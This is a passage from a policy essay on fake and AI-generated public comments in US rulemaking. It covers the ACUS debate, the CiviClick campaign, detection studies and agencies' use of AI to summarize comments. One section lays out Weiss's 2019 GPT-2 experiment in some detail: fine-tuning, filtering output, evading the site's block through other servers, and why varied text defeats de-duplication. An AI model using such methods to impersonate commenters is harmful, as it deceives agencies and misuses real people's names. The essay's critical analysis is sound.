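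The consultants' report, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, was more cautious. Its introduction noted only that nobody had found a violation of federal law.

Courts take the materiality requirement seriously. The National Law Review describes a case in which a man named Camick filed a provisional patent application under the false name "Wayne Camick". A jury convicted him under Section 1001, but the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that conviction. It held that the false name was not material, even though Camick meant it to mislead. A provisional application mainly reserves a date in case the applicant later seeks a full patent, and Camick had abandoned his.

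Public comments are different, because the agency has to consider them before it decides. The argument Feld describes also seems to set too high a standard. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, a statement is material if it is capable of influencing the decision, whether or not it does. One fake form letter probably fails this test, but millions might pass if, as May accepts, an extraordinary volume should make an agency pay special attention. In a rulemaking about access for disabled people, a false claim to use a wheelchair might also pass, since Mendelson is surely right that such facts about a commenter matter.

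Pierce wants ACUS to discourage falsely attributed comments, but the more firmly agencies insist that form letters have no effect on their decisions, the easier it is to argue that faking them is not a federal crime.

Feld's main reply was that influence on agency staff is the wrong test. The campaigns harmed the people whose names they used, whatever the FCC did with the comments. One told New York investigators, "We feel robbed of our rights." Political appointees and members of Congress, who can overturn a rule, care whether it is popular, and fake comments mislead them. Feld also argued that an agency that treats fraud as a nuisance will lose the public's trust. The point about the people named seems unanswerable. The broadband campaign's aim of giving the FCC's chairman cover for repeal supports the point about appointees and Congress. The point about trust is plausible, but Feld offered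 no measurement of its loss.

Feld also saw the consultants' wording as evidence that they didn't take the problem seriously. He wrote that they had renamed fraudulent comments "malattributed" because they found "fraud" too dramatic for something that mattered so little. Herz (2020) had already used the word in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*. Mendelson (2021), who also defended mass comments, used "Fraudulent" in the heading of *Comment from Senior Fellow Nina A. Mendelson* and "malattributed" in its text, and objected to neither.

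There is a reasonable case for avoiding "fraudulent", because fraud implies intent, and an organization may file comments honestly believing that a contractor obtained people's consent. But "malattributed" sounds like a clerical error. ACUS's final choice, "falsely attributed", seems better than both because it makes clear that the name is false without implying who is to blame. It does not address Feld's larger objection to putting genuine campaigns and stolen identities in the same category.

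### What each side would do instead

Public education is the only method of discouraging mass comments that Pierce or May describes in any detail. Mendelson also wants agencies to explain what makes a comment useful, but not to deter anyone. In practice the two kinds of guidance might look very similar. The difference would matter most to people without lawyers or technical training, who could easily take "this kind of comment does not help" to mean that they should not comment at all.

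*Public Comments Run Amok* (2021), a law review article, proposes that people sign on to someone else's comment instead of submitting their own, and that they have the option of verifying their identity. Signing on would be quick, which would help people with little time or money, but it could lose the personal details that some people add to form letters, unless the system left room for them. The signatures could also be false, as they could be in the joint filings that ACUS suggested.

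Optional verification would make it harder for a firm with a copied list of names to pose as the people on it. Anonymous comments would still be possible, but agencies might start to discount unverified comments, which would hurt people who lack identity documents or fear their employer's reaction. Mandatory checks would be worse for both groups. Livermore thought verification was technically feasible but acknowledged that it might make anonymous commenting more difficult.

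The reader who objected to the 2026 test suggested letting official organizations upload their members' comments in bulk, perhaps after giving a tax ID number. The reader argued that groups with reputations to protect don't want agencies to catch them lying. The 2017 broadband campaign is a serious counterexample, because its funders were well-known companies and their contractors still invented the consents. Small informal groups also might not have a tax ID.

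Feld wanted significant penalties for fraud, which would burden honest commenters the least. Enforcement has been weak. A 2019 Senate staff report, excerpted by Claremont McKenna College, found that only one of the agencies it contacted, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said it had referred suspicious activity to the FBI. Penalties would also have to reach the people who commission a campaign, which New York's did not. A duty to check a sample of the claimed consents would address this better than a larger fine for the contractor. Any such law should target the use of real people's identities, so that it doesn't punish someone who signs a comment with a pseudonym out of caution.

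May, Pierce and Mendelson all asked ACUS to return to the questions it had left open. In April 2026, ACUS began looking for consultants for a project called "Processing Public Comments in Rulemaking", according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it asked the public for information on how agencies process comments. The project's title suggests that ACUS is again more interested in how agencies handle comments than in how much weight they should give comment totals.

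## How generative AI changes the problem

### The Idaho experiment of 2019

The lead generators of 2017 used stock texts and lists of synonyms. Max Weiss later tested what a language model could do instead, using the federal comment site for Idaho's Medicaid waiver request. Idaho wanted to attach work-reporting requirements to its public health insurance for people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that decides on such waivers, collects public comments on them much as agencies do for proposed rules. Over four days in October 2019, Weiss's program filed 1,001 machine-written comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 that CMS received.

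Weiss describes the method in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* and estimates that such an operation would cost under $100. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them, kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant, and used a second program to paste them into the form at random intervals. After 897 comments, the site began refusing connections from Weiss's computer, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Every comment carried an identifying tag, and Weiss withdrew them all on the first business day after the comment period closed.

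To test whether people could spot the fakes, Weiss recruited judges on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 198 who finished the survey, 108 had passed a screening test by sorting at least five of six easy examples correctly. These 108 each judged 20 comments from a pool that was half machine-written, and on average they got 49.63% right, no better than chance. They took 69% of the machine-written comments and 67% of the human ones to be human. Nobody who saw a fake that began "As a physician and health educator" suspected it. The judges were more suspicious of some real comments, including one that had the words "Insert Comment Here" at the top.

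The test conditions made it somewhat easier for the generated comments to pass as human. Weiss had discarded about half of the output, the comments were short, and the judges, who were not Medicaid specialists, spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each one. But the smallest GPT-2 is tiny by 2026 standards, and a current model's output would need much less filtering.

### Why varied text gets past the filters

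De-duplication works on the 2017 templates because rotating synonyms leaves the rest of the letter unchanged, but a language model can write each comment from scratch. Two of Weiss's fake comments open with the same 20-word sentence but have little in common after it, so software that looks for 95% similarity would treat them as separate comments. If the beekeepers in the hypothetical pesticide docket had a model rewrite their letter for each of 100,000 senders, the software would find hardly any groups of similar comments, and staff would again face about 3,300 hours of reading.

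Software that groups comments by meaning would recover much of that time. It would not show that anyone had organized the comments, because 100,000 people could independently make the same complaint in different words.

Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, such as reCAPTCHA, as a quick and imperfect fix. They test whether a person is submitting the comment, but that person can submit text a machine wrote, so the protection depends on the size of the campaign. At 30 seconds a comment, one person could file all of Weiss's comments by hand in a little over eight hours. The broadband campaign's 8.5 million would take the same person about 34 years of full-time work. CAPTCHAs would therefore seriously hinder another campaign of that size but hardly hinder one in an ordinary docket, where 50 well-written fakes might be the majority.

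Weiss also suggested sending a code to each commenter's email address or phone. A well-funded campaign could buy the addresses and numbers, but it would leave a trail for investigators. Agencies would have to stop accepting anonymous comments or mark them as unverified.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* argues that the existing safeguards on Regulations.gov would be enough even if ChatGPT supplied a virtually unlimited number of comments. Similarly, Dooling told Nextgov in 2023 that agencies were used to checking facts and judging the merits of comments. Staff can assess an argument whoever wrote it, but claims of personal experience are harder to verify. Weiss's model invented a social worker with 35 years in Idaho and a parent with diabetes, and an agency has no easy way to check whether such people exist.

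Balla told Nextgov that people were really worried about huge numbers of computer-generated comments arriving under false names. Farrell and Schneier had feared something close to this in 2021.

### The CiviClick campaign in Southern California

The most prominent case since then came in June 2025, when the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the messages to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots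 advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the local gas utility's parent company, but he did not answer the newspaper's question about who had paid for the campaign.

The air district contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it. The district correctly said it could draw no definitive conclusion about the whole batch. The three denials are good evidence that some comments used people's names without their consent, but they do not show how common this was, because the 167 people who did not reply might be mostly supporters who ignored an official email or mostly people who had never heard of the campaign.

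Staff noticed other oddities. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick email address, though this could also happen if a company sent letters on behalf of willing supporters. One message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4% responded, which is possible for a genuine campaign. The company's records of what each person agreed to would be much better evidence than the oddities or the response rate.

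There is even less evidence that AI wrote the comments. The republished article has "AI-Generated" in its headline, but according to its text it is "not clear how AI was deployed". Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalize messages. A Sierra Club adviser told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial, but offered no direct evidence against it. Some of the confusion comes from the word "generated", which Clevinger himself used to describe the 20,000 messages. It can mean either writing the text or recruiting people to send it.

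Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a letter to the Attorney General and four district attorneys. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote. Planning Magazine later reported that the district had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments and was considering human verification for every submission.

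Takemura describes two similar disputes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as senders of emails against air-quality rules said they had never sent them. The firm behind that campaign, Speak4, also advertises its AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails that CiviClick had helped produce about a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on them had not written. No one established in either case that a model wrote the emails, but the accusations have persisted. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules on gas water heaters.

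It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the South Coast vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink boasted that they had helped sway the outcome. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The board also includes elected officials, who probably care more about the number of comments than federal agency staff do. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered.

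### How much of a federal docket AI writes

Few people have tried to measure AI authorship in federal dockets. For *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings, on telephone networks and satellite licensing, through the AI detector Pangram. Pangram classified 131 as fully human, two as fully AI-generated, and 11 as containing some AI text. In one of those 11, from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections on the company's main legal concerns scored as human, while most of the later, more routine sections scored above 50% on Pangram's AI scale. The institute compared this to lawyers reusing templates and old filings. It had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write the post and disclosed this at the top.

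These numbers are weak evidence about mass campaigns because the sample was only 144 comments, mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations. Detectors also miss some AI-generated text and flag some human writing. The share could be much higher in dockets where individuals write most of the comments.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, gathered a far larger collection of 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026, but left the detection of AI-written comments for later work. They prompted five models to suggest changes to the proposed rules in 558 dockets and compared the results with the public's comments. Between 65% and 80% of the stylistic features in the models' comments also appeared in the public's. Without extra help, however, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made.

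The models were also much milder than the public. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% of people's. It made procedural points about four times as often as people did and almost never argued from experience. Newer models may do better, since the strongest one tested was GPT-5. Even so, a campaign can use a model that misjudges public opinion, because it supplies the opinion itself and needs only the style, which the models already had.

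### AI help for genuine commenters

A comment's honesty depends on whether the named person agreed to it and whether its factual claims are true. A person who asks a chatbot to improve a comment, checks the result and files it under their own name has not deceived anyone. The firms that copied names for the net neutrality docket did deceive people, and they did it without generative AI. Treating AI authorship as a sign of fraud would punish honest people who use chatbots and fail to catch firms like these.

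Some evidence suggests that language models do help people write comments. In an experiment reported in *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model found the task easier, whatever their education, and reviewers rated their comments higher. The gain was no larger for people with less education, so the gap between groups did not close. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the gain may still matter more to people with less education, because it could make their comments good enough for policymakers to take seriously.

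The model did not improve participants' own sense of how well they understood the policy. This is a weakness because people who don't understand a proposal will struggle to notice the model's errors. The ratings also measured quality as reviewers saw it, and better prose is of little use to an agency that needs new facts.

AI could be more useful for drawing out what people already know. A beekeeper who would never write a comment from scratch could answer three questions about lost hives and let a model turn the answers into a paragraph, giving the agency information that a form letter leaves out. The same tool could just as easily invent the losses, so organizations that offer it would need to show members the finished text before filing it. Spangher and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 relevant facts improved the match with real claims more than telling it to speak for a particular group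 did. This also suggests that the value of a comment lies in the commenter's own information.

Abuse of generative AI may also hurt people who use it honestly. The Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, the less credible all comments will become. If officials start to discount anything that sounds like a chatbot, people who needed help with the writing are the most likely to lose influence.

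### Agencies' use of AI to read comments

Agencies also use AI to analyze the comments they receive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does so with a generative AI tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Justice Department's Docketscope looks for duplicate and computer-generated comments, groups the rest by topic and picks out substantive arguments. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven agencies that report using AI to support comment analysis. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* puts the number at ten or more, including the Agriculture Department and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

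Using AI to summarize comments is attractive, particularly if varied text defeats ordinary de-duplication, but a summary can lose some of a comment's meaning. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, took 182 real comments, removed any clues to the writer's identity, and added invented names and occupations. Eight models then produced more than 106,000 summaries of the different versions. When a comment was attributed to a "street vendor" instead of a "financial analyst", its summary kept less of the meaning, used simpler language and shifted in tone. Gender made no difference, race had no consistent effect, and added spelling and grammar errors hardly mattered.

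The occupation effect held for every model, though its size varied by provider. The effect may still be small, because an experiment of this size can detect very small differences. Kim and colleagues tested general-purpose models because outsiders have no access to the agencies' own systems. An agency could remove commenters' occupations before summarizing, but they are sometimes relevant. For example, a street vendor probably knows more than a financial analyst about a rule on street vending.

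The legal risk arises because agencies must still answer significant comments when software does the reading. Suppose a docket contains 50 significant comments and a tool has a 98% chance of catching each one. The chance that it misses at least one is about 64%, and a court can overturn a rule over one unanswered objection. Former federal officials have warned that courts may reject actions in which agencies used AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a related concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

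Human readers also miss things, especially after thousands of letters, so the software should be compared with tired staff and contractors. Agencies could reduce the risk by linking every summary to the original comments and having staff read a random sample of what the software set aside.

Even with good summaries, an agency could answer every significant comment without any official having thought about one. An essay in Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the APA treats written work as a stand-in for thought, and that this may fail now that models can read, summarize and draft with little human effort. The essay acknowledges critics' view that officials often don't engage deeply even when they do the work themselves, because they become attached to a proposal long before the public sees it. The concern grows if models also write the proposals. *Some First Principles on Large Language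 Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to use Google's Gemini to write them.

### ACUS returns to the subject

On April 23, 2026, ACUS announced a project that addresses many of the same issues, "Processing Public Comments in Rulemaking". Yale Journal on Regulation published the call for consultants, who are to study how agencies receive comments, make them available, analyze them and develop responses. The call specifically mentions how agencies use contractors and how they buy and use technology, "including artificial intelligence or other algorithmic tools". It mentions AI only as something agencies use and does not mention AI-written comments or false names, though a study of how agencies receive comments would be hard to do without addressing them.

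Proposals were due by June 12, and the consulting fees are capped at $25,000. On October 26, ACUS published its request for public input in the Federal Register. Marcum and Paine hoped their data on comment volumes would help people respond to it. The consultants will write a report, work with a committee on recommendations and take part in a meeting of the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028. Any new recommendation would come at least six and a half years after the 2021 one, and agencies are choosing their AI tools in the meantime.
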